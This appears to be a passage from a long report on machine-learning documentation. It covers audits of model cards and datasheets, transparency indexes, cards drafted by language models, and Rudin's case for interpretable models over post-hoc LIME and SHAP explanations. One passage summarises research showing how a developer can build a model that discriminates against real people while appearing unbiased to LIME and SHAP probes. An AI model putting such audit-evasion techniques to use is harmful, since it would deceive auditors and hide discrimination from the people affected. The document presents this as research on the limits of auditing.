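The results from lay participants are most relevant to people such as loan applicants and patients. They may not apply to experts, because a loan officer who has read thousands of files, or a doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous, might notice an odd weight that a Mechanical Turk worker would miss. None of these experiments tested loan officers, doctors or regulators on a model from their own field.

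### A trial of datasheets against model cards

No published experiment appears to have given some readers a datasheet and others a model card for the same faulty model and compared how many found the fault. Researchers have studied whether model cards affect downloads, but downloads don't measure whether readers notice faults.

A good trial would recruit people who choose models for a living, such as buyers at banks and hospitals. They would review four models and decide whether to approve each one. One model would have a bad proxy label, one would lack data on an important group, one would rely on a shortcut such as recognizing the hospital, and one would have no serious fault. The fourth model is essential because, without it, a document that made people reject every model would look like a success.

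The researchers would randomly assign each person to one of five conditions:

- a short product description only
- the description and a datasheet
- the description and a model card
- the description, a datasheet and a model card
- the description and a document of similar length, containing facts that are true but irrelevant

Each person should stay in the same condition for all four models, because someone who had read a datasheet's question about representativeness might ask it about the next model even without a datasheet. The irrelevant document would show whether a datasheet or model card works because of its contents or merely because there is more to read.

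The main outcome would be whether the person identified the right fault and either rejected the model or approved it with a suitable restriction. The researchers would record this before asking about bias or ethics, because such questions seem to have acted as prompts in Boyd's interviews. Judges who did not know which documents a person had seen would score the answers.

If 35% of people found a given fault with one document and 50% with the other, the trial would need about 170 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Judging by the faults in the previous section, more people should find the proxy label with the datasheet, and more should find the missing group with the model card if it reports that group's error rate. Both documents would have to be complete and honest, so the trial would measure the most they can help a reader.

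## How complete and reliable are published datasheets and model cards?

In practice, developers choose what to disclose in datasheets and model cards. Audits of published cards have found that developers usually describe how they built a model or dataset, but much less often describe how it fails.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models and datasets. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site on October 1, 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. (The paper's text gives 44.2%, which does not match its counts.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

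| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found these sections by searching for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact. The percentages therefore measure how often developers wrote anything at all on a subject. The average card had 191 words.

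The researchers sorted sentences by topic and found performance results in only 26.9% of the cards' evaluation sections, though this method may have missed figures that appeared only in tables. Developers who did report results tended to give one score for the whole test set, without breaking it down by group.

Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, for instance that the model was "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but buyers can't learn from them how the model fails or who is affected.

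The share of model cards that described training rose over time, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections fell. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the fall may reflect the arrival of new developers more than any change in what established developers wrote.

### What happened when researchers added cards

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card affects how much people use a model. They chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded, all of which had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a new card of about 600 words for each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose pages they left alone. The method is called difference in differences:

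effect = change for models with new cards − change for models left alone

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a seasonal dip in downloads.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, compared with 2.4% for the models left alone. For the 16 models in the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group's downloads did not change significantly.

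Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is unconvincing because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. A result that appears in a small batch but not in a larger one is weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

Downloads are also the wrong measure of whether cards expose faults. If a vendor added a warning that it had tested its face-recognition model on hardly any children, a school that read the warning should look elsewhere, and downloads should fall. Downloads might rise because the new card explained how to install the model. The experiment did not record whether anyone read the limitations, found a fault or chose a more suitable model.

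A much larger study has the same gap. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face in February 2026. Cards for the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Card lengths in the two groups overlapped substantially. If one model were picked at random from each group, the popular model would have the longer card about 65% of the time. The study shows only a correlation, and popularity may lead developers to write longer cards. None of the 31 features measured in the study recorded whether a card described the model's limitations.

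### Dataset cards

Hugging Face also has a template for dataset cards, with five sections and far fewer questions than a full datasheet. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. More than half had a card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any content.

As with models, popular datasets had better documentation. Datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with such cards, 86.0% had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

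A filled section can still be short. The template's section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%. A developer could learn the name and format of every column in a table of loans but not whose loans they were. When creators wrote about bias, they sometimes gave useful details, such as an imbalance between male and female speakers in a speech dataset.

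### Newer audits

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them. They found safety-specific fields for 376 models, but only 183 had documentation that contained a keyword about harmful bias.

Their main complaint is vagueness. Safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how the developer tested the model, what failures the tests found or what conditions made them worse. Nobody can check such a warning, because no result could contradict it. The lender's card would have the same problem if it warned only that the model may be less accurate for some applicants, instead of reporting that it refuses 25% of good borrowers in group B.

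Chae and colleagues also point to missing information about a model's ancestry. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgments of which answers are better, and the new model may inherit faults this way. Cards rarely disclose the connection in a standard form. Among these 500 models, the number of downloads did not predict how much a card covered such matters, and who developed the model mattered far more. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, which compared popular models with obscure ones.

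Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face model cards and graded each subject as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. This makes it hard for a buyer to compare two cards or for software to collect the same fact from thousands.

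That 90% isn't comparable with the 15.4% of cards that had an evaluation section in 2022, so the two figures don't show that cards improved sixfold. Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those for thousands of hobby projects, while Mamirov and colleagues chose 100 and used different criteria.

Even model cards that researchers chose for their quality are often incomplete. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, started with 1,000 of the site's most popular models and kept 48 whose cards were in English and had at least 1,000 words, with no more than one from any organization. They sorted the contents into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Of the 48 cards, 44 gave no intersectional results, 27 did not name the groups or conditions tested, and 13 had nothing under ethical considerations. Some blanks are reasonable,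 such as a missing decision threshold for a model that writes text, but a reader would need intersectional results to find a fault like the one in *Gender Shades*.

### The largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies behind the best-known models on 100 indicators. Each indicator concerns one piece of information, such as the size of the training data, and has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

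For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 companies did. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search for public information and then checked what the agents found. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

#### How much of the fall is real?

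The two averages are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the editions. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. They also made some criteria stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation". A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

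The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted a report and could earn points for facts it had never published. In 2025 only some companies prepared their own reports, and they scored considerably higher than the others, so part of a score reflects willingness to answer the researchers' questions.

Some companies became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Scores fell by 37 points at Mistral, 29 at Meta and 14 at OpenAI, but by only 2 to 6 at Amazon, Anthropic and Google. Because the index had so many new criteria, the smaller drops may not reflect any change in disclosure. The safest conclusion is that disclosure was low in 2025 and some companies had cut back, though the index cannot measure by how much.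 No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

#### Training data

Twenty of the 100 indicators cover where a company got its data, how the company processed it, and what languages and subjects it contains. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, along with computing power and what happens to models after release. Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about the data they used.

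Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as other companies on the indicators about data, computing power and other resources for building a model. Business customers may be better able than consumers to demand this information. Developers can also release a model's weights without adequately describing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

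The 20 data indicators leave out much of what a datasheet covers, including which groups of people appear in the data and whether they consented. A company could therefore earn all 20 points without revealing that its data contained hardly any children.

#### One company, two very different scores

Mamirov and colleagues used an automated system to rate the documentation of 50 models. A search tool gathered public documents, three language models classified each subject as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the system used the majority classification. The evaluation cost less than $3 in total. xAI was among the best, with a score of about 80%.

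The contrast with xAI's 14 out of 100 has several possible causes. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks and only 15% to data, whereas the index also covers business matters such as who uses the model. The Atlas examined documents for Grok 4.1, while the index's researchers had finished scoring before October 2025. The automated judges may also have given scores that were too high. To interpret a claim that a company is "80% transparent", readers need to know which disclosures were scored.

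Even with this more favorable method, large gaps remained. Each of the 50 models could earn up to 4 points for documenting tests of deceptive behavior, and together they lost 148 of the 200 possible points, or 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 58% of those for child safety.

### Why developers leave things out

Writing a basic card does not take long. The new cards in the download experiment took about 40 minutes each, or around 28 hours for all 42. But the person who wrote them mostly organized information that developers had already published. Producing new information, such as a precise error rate for women in group B, would take the lender far more work.

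Developers also often lack the labels needed to compare groups. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, had no skin type labels for their smile detector. A blank section on group results may therefore reflect an obstacle like this as well as neglect.

Legal risk gives large developers a reason not to disclose their data. A company that lists the books and websites it used makes it easier for their owners to sue, and Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Mamirov and colleagues add that detailed disclosure can help competitors, and that the facts needed for it are often scattered among engineers, safety staff and communications teams. They argue for these explanations but do not measure how much each contributes.

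Even people willing to document a dataset well may not know what to include. Heger and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer datasheet questions. The practitioners usually documented data ad hoc. They found it hard to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, and they did not connect the questions with the harms they were meant to prevent.

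Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool that reminds data scientists to fill in a model card, especially its ethics sections, while they develop the model. They found in a lab study that the tool improved documentation. This fits Boyd's experiment, in which the datasheet seemed to work partly as a prompt. A lab study cannot show whether people keep answering the prompts when a deadline is near and nobody checks.

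Developers gain little from writing a thorough model card. The download experiment gives them little reason to expect more users, and an honest limitations section may deter some. Five of the largest companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored near the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

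### Are the claims in a card true?

All these audits measure whether developers disclosed something, but none involved running the models to check whether the cards were right. A card with every section filled in could still contain a false error rate.

Liang and colleagues point out that model cards, unlike scientific papers, are not peer reviewed. The person who writes a card usually works for the organization that made the model, and chooses the tests, the threshold and the results to report. Epic, for example, measured the accuracy of its sepsis model against a definition of sepsis that suited the way it trained the model, so the figures could mislead hospitals that wanted the model to catch cases before their doctors did.

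Toma and colleagues also found plain errors, with developers' own files contradicting one another. For the language model BLOOM, one file gave the vocabulary as 250,880 tokens and the accompanying paper gave 250,680. For a version of OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, the paper gave 80 input frequency channels and the configuration file gave 128. These discrepancies would harm few users, but they were easy to find only because the same number appeared in two places. A wrong error rate for women in group B would normally appear only once, so an outsider would need the test data to discover it.

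Wan and colleagues found that the largest companies published many evaluations of their models' abilities and risks but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects memory of questions and answers the model had already seen.

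There is much less evidence on how often model cards contain false or selective claims than on how often they leave sections blank. To check whether the claims are true, auditors would take a random sample of cards, run the models on the tests described and compare their results with those reported. They would also need new test cases, because a developer can report a correct score on a test on which its model does unusually well.

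### Cards drafted by language models

A language model can fill in a template in minutes, which would fix blank sections if the answers were good. The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted documentation automated wherever possible. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to think about their choices.

Automation has clearly helped with one kind of fact, environmental impact. Of the 639 cards in the 2022 audit that mentioned it, 542 contained text that a model-building tool had inserted automatically. Without those tools, only about 0.3% of all cards would have had the section. The tools could add this text because they track emissions during training and the task required no judgment.

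Toma and colleagues gave a language model the papers and files for their 48 popular models, but not the existing cards, and had it write new ones. Two other language models, with a third to settle disagreements, checked each section against the files it cited. These checkers found no errors in 26 of the 48 drafts, and between one and three incorrect sections out of 34 in each of the rest. Most errors misstated something in a source, such as the size of a dataset, and about 23% were unsupported guesses. The researchers did not verify the checkers' verdicts themselves. The checkers also compared the drafts only with the developer's files, so a false claim in the developer's paper would have passed as correct.

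The drafts filled some gaps and opened others. The table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing in a given section.

| Section | Cards by developers | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Intersectional results | 44 | 41 |
| Groups and conditions tested | 27 | 19 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |

The language model could extract a threshold from a paper, but it had no source for intersectional results that nobody had produced. It also left caveats blank four times as often as the developers had. The developers' caveats may have come from experience with their own models that nobody had recorded elsewhere.

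Language models also tend to invent text in the sections where errors matter most. In a separate test, Toma and colleagues told a model to rearrange the 48 existing cards under standard headings without adding anything. People had to correct invented or misread content in about 10% of all sections and in 31% of the sections on ethical considerations.

#### Borrowed limitations

*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in model cards. It first searches a model's paper and web page for each piece of information. If a field is still empty, it writes an entry based on the cards of similar models. The designers forbid this for facts such as the developer's name, but allow it for intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations.

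Suppose the lender left its limitations section empty and the system copied a warning from another lender's card that predictions may be less reliable for people with short credit histories. The warning is plausible but untested on this model. An audit that counts sections would record an improvement, but the reader would be worse off, because an empty section at least shows that the lender has provided nothing. Appel's view that a poor automated document is better than none does not hold in a case like this.

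The system's evaluation is itself an example of selective reporting. The abstract states that the system "surpasses human-authored data cards". Two language models rated its data cards above versions that people had prepared for comparison, but both groups of human raters preferred the people's versions.

| Who rated the data cards (average score out of 5) | AI-written | Prepared by people |
|---|---|---|
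| GPT-5-nano | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.48 | 4.31 |
| First group of students | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| Second group of students | 2.74 | 3.70 |

The paper reports the students' ratings in full, but its abstract omits them. The same disagreement could affect any card that one language model writes and another approves.

#### Drafts and decisions

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second test from largely the same team, compared how well ten language models write cards from research papers. The best model left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the reference data cards. These figures are only a rough guide, because the reference cards were also largely written by language models, with people checking samples. Giving the best model the project's code repository and web page as well as the paper hardly improved its results. On average,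 the ten models did worst on subjects such as ethics and maintenance, about which the papers contained little. The researchers recommend treating the generated cards as drafts that a person must check.

That recommendation answers only part of Gebru and colleagues' objection. A person who checks a finished draft may correct its facts without asking what is missing, and by then it is too late to change how the data was collected. None of these tests measured whether automation makes developers think less about their data, but they show that the software works best with facts that somebody has already recorded. It could count the lender's 50,000 loans and calculate the share with late payments, but it could not discover from those records that the lender had deleted everyone without a credit card.

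## When is an interpretable model preferable to a documented black box?

Good documentation describes how a model performs on many people, but not how it reached one person's result. A lender can show applicants how it reached their results by using a rule they can read. The best-known argument for using interpretable models is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues against building a black box and then adding a post-hoc explanation, but does not consider whether a datasheet and a model card could make a black box acceptable.

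### Rudin's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Errors in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, parole or medical treatment, can do great harm.
2. A post-hoc explanation cannot fully match the model it explains, so people cannot depend on it to find those errors.
3. An interpretable model that is just as accurate often exists.
4. Organizations should therefore use the interpretable model.

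Rudin adds that the company selling a model rarely suffers from the model's mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a wrong entry in a complicated score, while the company that designed the score is unaffected.

On accuracy, Cynthia Rudin relies on the Rashomon set argument and her own experience. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found faults in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 contest run by FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well, and one of them won a prize. Both examples use tabular data, on which later benchmarks have also found small accuracy gaps between interpretable models and black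 boxes.

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. This is true of an explanation meant to reproduce the whole model, but a statement about a single decision can be partial and still true. For example, a lender can rerun its network without an applicant's late payment and, if the result changes, truthfully tell her so. Rudin's premise is therefore too strong as stated, and much depends on how often the explanations in use mislead people.

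### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose the lender's neural network decides 10,000 applications, and a simple second model meant to explain it makes the same decision in 90% of them. In the other 1,000 cases, the second model gives reasons for a decision the network did not make, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

A high rate of agreement between a neural network and a second model meant to explain it can also hide a complete failure. If the network refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, a second model that approves everyone agrees with it 90% of the time but cannot explain any of the refusals. A lender that reports agreement should at least report it separately for the applicants who were refused.

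Even if the two models agreed on every decision, they might use different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. In her data, race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a second model could predict COMPAS scores partly from race even if COMPAS never uses race. A defendant might then be told that he is high risk because he is Black, when COMPAS actually used his age and criminal history.

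### COMPAS: a documented black box

The documentation for COMPAS described the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales, all calculated from 137 questionnaire items, but the vendor kept the weights secret. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested whether this description was right.

The researchers reasoned that people with no criminal history before the current arrest should have the lowest possible scores for their age. If the score depended on age as the vendor described, the lowest scores at each age would fall on a straight line. They fell on a curve instead, with the general reoffending score dropping by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50. The researchers lacked many of the questionnaire answers, including all 12 on work and education, and only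 the vendor could confirm their result.

If Rudin and colleagues are right, an error in COMPAS's documentation affected the public debate about racial bias. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants received higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal history, but its analysis assumed that scores vary with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues do not show that COMPAS is fair, and some of its questions, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage, look like proxies for poverty.

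Secrecy also makes wrong inputs hard to find. Rudin supposes that people filling in the COMPAS questionnaire make a mistake in 1% of entries. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one among 137 entries is

1 − 0.99^137 ≈ 75%

For the lender's points card, which uses four facts, it is about 4%. These figures overstate the difference in wrong decisions, because a mistake in one of 137 entries may hardly change the score, while a mistake in one of four often will. But people have received wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal records, and had no way to correct them after the decision. Rudin and colleagues also found many defendants with long records and low scores, and could not tell whether the low scores were mistakes.

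A readable rule does not prevent data errors. In at least one case, wrong data in a transparent scoring system contributed to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. COMPAS is a poor example of a model too complex to understand. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, the model would be interpretable if the vendor published it.

### How LIME and SHAP produce their reasons

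LIME and SHAP are the two best-known methods for explaining a single prediction. LIME fits a simple model g to the black box's outputs on altered copies of an applicant's record. It looks for the g with the lowest value of

sum of closeness × (black box's output − g's output)² + penalty for complexity

The sum covers all the altered copies, and those closest to the real applicant count most. If g is linear, its weights are given as the reasons for the prediction.

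SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It starts with the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and measures how much each changes the average. Because the change depends on the order, a feature's SHAP value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. Twenty features can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways, so software usually estimates the values.

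SHAP can assign zero importance to the feature that decides the result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with a model that has two yes-or-no features. The table gives the model's output.

| | B is no | B is yes |
|---|---|---|
| A is no | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A is yes | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both features are "yes", so the output is 1. A being "yes" is enough to guarantee this, whatever B is. The average of all four outputs is 0.75. Revealing A first raises the average to 1, a change of +0.25. Revealing B first raises it to 1.25, and revealing A then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. A's SHAP value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, while B's is 0.25.

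The arithmetic is correct, and SHAP's defenders could answer that the method measures departures from an average. But a refused applicant would probably take a SHAP value of zero to mean that the feature did not matter. Létoffé and colleagues propose crediting features whose values guarantee the prediction. Their examples prove that the problem can occur but don't show how common it is.

#### A credit refusal

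In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) found a related problem in a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give refused applicants. The method compares a refused applicant with an approved one and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores.

Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, so history and credit use get 2 each. A letter with room for two reasons would then list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed item. If that figure was wrong, the letter would give the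 applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking items by the effect of removing each one does not always work either. If the lender adds a single penalty when either of two things is wrong, and both are, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to decide what purpose the reasons should serve, because mathematics alone cannot settle how to choose them.

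The same difficulty affects tests of explanations. One common test keeps only the listed features and checks that the prediction stays the same, while another removes them and checks that the prediction changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with late payments or high debt, and an applicant has both. An explanation that lists only the late payments passes the first test and fails the second.

Other reasons are too vague to act on. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a method that assigns responsibility to groups of related facts, so an applicant might learn that her revolving credit counted against her, but not whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

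#### Explanations that hide discrimination

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit the artificial records on which these methods rely. Because such records often look different from real ones, a model can discriminate against real people but make unbiased predictions on the artificial records, which hides the discrimination from LIME and SHAP. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews later work which proved that developers can still deceive auditors who rely on post-hoc explanations and never inspect the model itself, even when the model's predictions are public.

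A developer can change the explanation of a model's decision without altering the model. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and changed only how they described people's ages to SHAP. For one person, grouping ages into 12 bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the SHAP importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts often group data in these ways for ordinary reasons, so a lender could mislead an auditor without intending to.

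SHAP's results can also change from one model to another. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used records of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the strongest and weakest predictors kept similar ranks across models, but the ranks of those in the middle often changed. Some of these changes may reflect real differences between the models. They still matter to an applicant whose letter lists three or four reasons, because the last reason may be one of the middle-ranked predictors.

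### Can an imperfect explanation still help?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can be useful even though they are approximate. It points out that human experts often cannot describe how they reached a judgment, and that scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. With the heatmaps, they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The paper also describes other studies in which explanations increased overreliance or made teams perform worse.

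A radiologist can look at the highlighted area and judge whether there is a lesion, so a misleading heatmap need not lead to a wrong diagnosis. Someone refused a loan cannot independently check the lender's reasons. The defense is therefore stronger for professionals who can examine the case themselves.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) doubts that explaining recommendations is the right approach, since people often accept or reject a recommendation without engaging with the explanation. Miller proposes that software instead present evidence for and against each option a person is considering, without recommending one. A loan officer might see the facts for and against approval, and then decide. This would suit important decisions that people have time to consider, but not a lender that handles thousands of applications a day.

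### The refused applicant

A model card does not explain individual results, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations does not apply to it. Its figures may be false, but it cannot mislead an applicant about why she was refused. The remaining question is whether it is as useful to her as a readable rule.

Suppose a woman who has never paid late applies to the lender that uses the points card. She uses 90% of her credit, has a verified income, and has had her accounts for three years on average. The credit bureau has mixed up her file with someone else's, so her record shows one late payment. She scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the lender refuses her.

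The loan applicant's score sheet lists 2 points for a late payment. She knows she paid on time, and she can calculate that without those points she would score 1 and get the loan. She can send the lender proof and ask it to correct that line.

Now suppose the lender uses a neural network and publishes an accurate model card. The applicant, who belongs to group B, learns from the card that the network refuses 25% of the people in her group who would repay. She may also learn that 30% of the people it refuses would have repaid. Both figures give her reason to suspect a mistake, but she cannot tell whether the lender made one in her case or which entry in her file to check. She might learn from the datasheet that the bureau sometimes confuses people's files, but not whether it confused hers.

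The lender could keep the network and send her the facts it had used. She could then spot the late payment, and the lender could run the network again with the corrected record. This would work almost as well as the score sheet if there were only four facts, but with 137 she would have many more entries to check and no idea which ones mattered. She would also have to trust the lender's second run, since she could not repeat the calculation.

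The lender might instead tell her about a change that would have led to approval, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If the network treated her as the points card does, any of three changes would have been enough: having no late payment, using no more than 80% of her credit, or having accounts older than five years. A letter that mentioned only her credit use would be true, but she might spend months paying down debt when she only needed to correct an error. Rudin similarly objects that the easiest change depends on the person, and the lender does not know which it is.

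### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations can harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concluded that where people understand causes poorly, they should rely on careful tests of whether something works.

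If a readable model finds 850 of every 1,000 cancers and a black box finds 900 with no more false alarms, a hospital that uses the readable model will miss 50 more of them. Rudin's argument does not apply here, because it depends on the readable model being equally accurate. She and London disagree partly about how often such gaps occur and partly about how far people can trust the tests.

London wants developers to test a model on several datasets, compare it with existing care in trials that follow new patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it. He also wants doctors to use it only for the task it was tested on. A developer's own figures are not enough, because a model can do much worse elsewhere, as Epic's sepsis model did at the University of Michigan.

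Like Caruana, London points out that the pneumonia model's prediction about asthma was correct for patients who received the usual care. He also warns that a readable rule may lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause. But reading a rule is how people recognized the danger of basing admissions on that prediction. A trial of admission decisions might have revealed the danger only after some asthmatic patients had gone home without the care they needed.

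### What is interpretability for?

In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that interpretability is too vague to be a useful goal, and that people usually want it as a means to something else. Hatherley and colleagues summarize three of the problems she discusses: doctors need good grounds for accepting a model's output, a way to detect discrimination, and a way to resolve disagreements between the model and their own judgment. Krishnan argues that other methods may solve these problems as well or better.

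Her objection is strongest when the concern is discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru found the errors on darker-skinned women by testing face software, without examining its weights. Independent tests can also give a doctor good reason to rely on a model, as trials do for a drug.

Disagreements are harder to settle with a documented black box than with an interpretable model. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant paid late because she was in the hospital. On the points card, he can see that the late payment cost her 2 points and decide whether to disregard it. With a network and a model card, he cannot tell how much it counted. Rudin makes the same point about COMPAS, which does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge could learn from a model card to consider that separately, but not how much to adjust a score without seeing how it was calculated.

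In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote also judges interpretability by its purposes, and considers opacity in medical models a problem to the extent that it prevents people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or from combining a doctor's judgment with the model's output. Documents and tests suit the first purpose well, and a readable rule may help more with the second.

#### What clinicians ask for

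Recent interviews suggest that clinicians want much of the information that model documentation contains. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know who was included in the training data and who was left out, so they could judge whether a model suited a particular patient. Several found AUC hard to apply and preferred figures such as the share of cases a model misses. They also wanted specific warnings about when not to use a model.

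The researchers identified four main themes, and seeing the model's rule was not one of them. This gives Krishnan some support, but the researchers had steered the conversation toward documents by asking people to comment on three kinds of document. They also recruited clinicians who were willing to talk about AI, all from specialist or academic hospitals.

One clinician said that some patients in their sixties function like people over 70, and that some 72-year-olds do better than their age suggests. A doctor who wants to adjust a prediction for such differences needs to know how much the model relied on age, which the documentation leaves out.

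In the interviews, participants liked the model card least of the three formats. They most liked the first page of Model Facts, a label designed for clinicians, but also wanted the details about training data that they found in a longer research checklist. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences. A hospital that chooses a documented black box should therefore not assume that a standard model card will meet its doctors' needs.

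### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies often object that publishing a model would destroy its commercial value. Rudin accepts that companies can profit from secret models and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that become public. She and her colleagues also argue that courts do not need secrecy to encourage research on reoffending, because academics already publish equally accurate models.

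Lending is a harder case, since a bank that predicts defaults better than its rivals makes more money. The bank could show its full rule only to a regulator and give each applicant her own score sheet. But with just 16 kinds of applicant, people who compared their sheets would soon reconstruct the points card. Rudin notes that this ease of reconstruction gives companies an incentive to make secret models more complicated than necessary.

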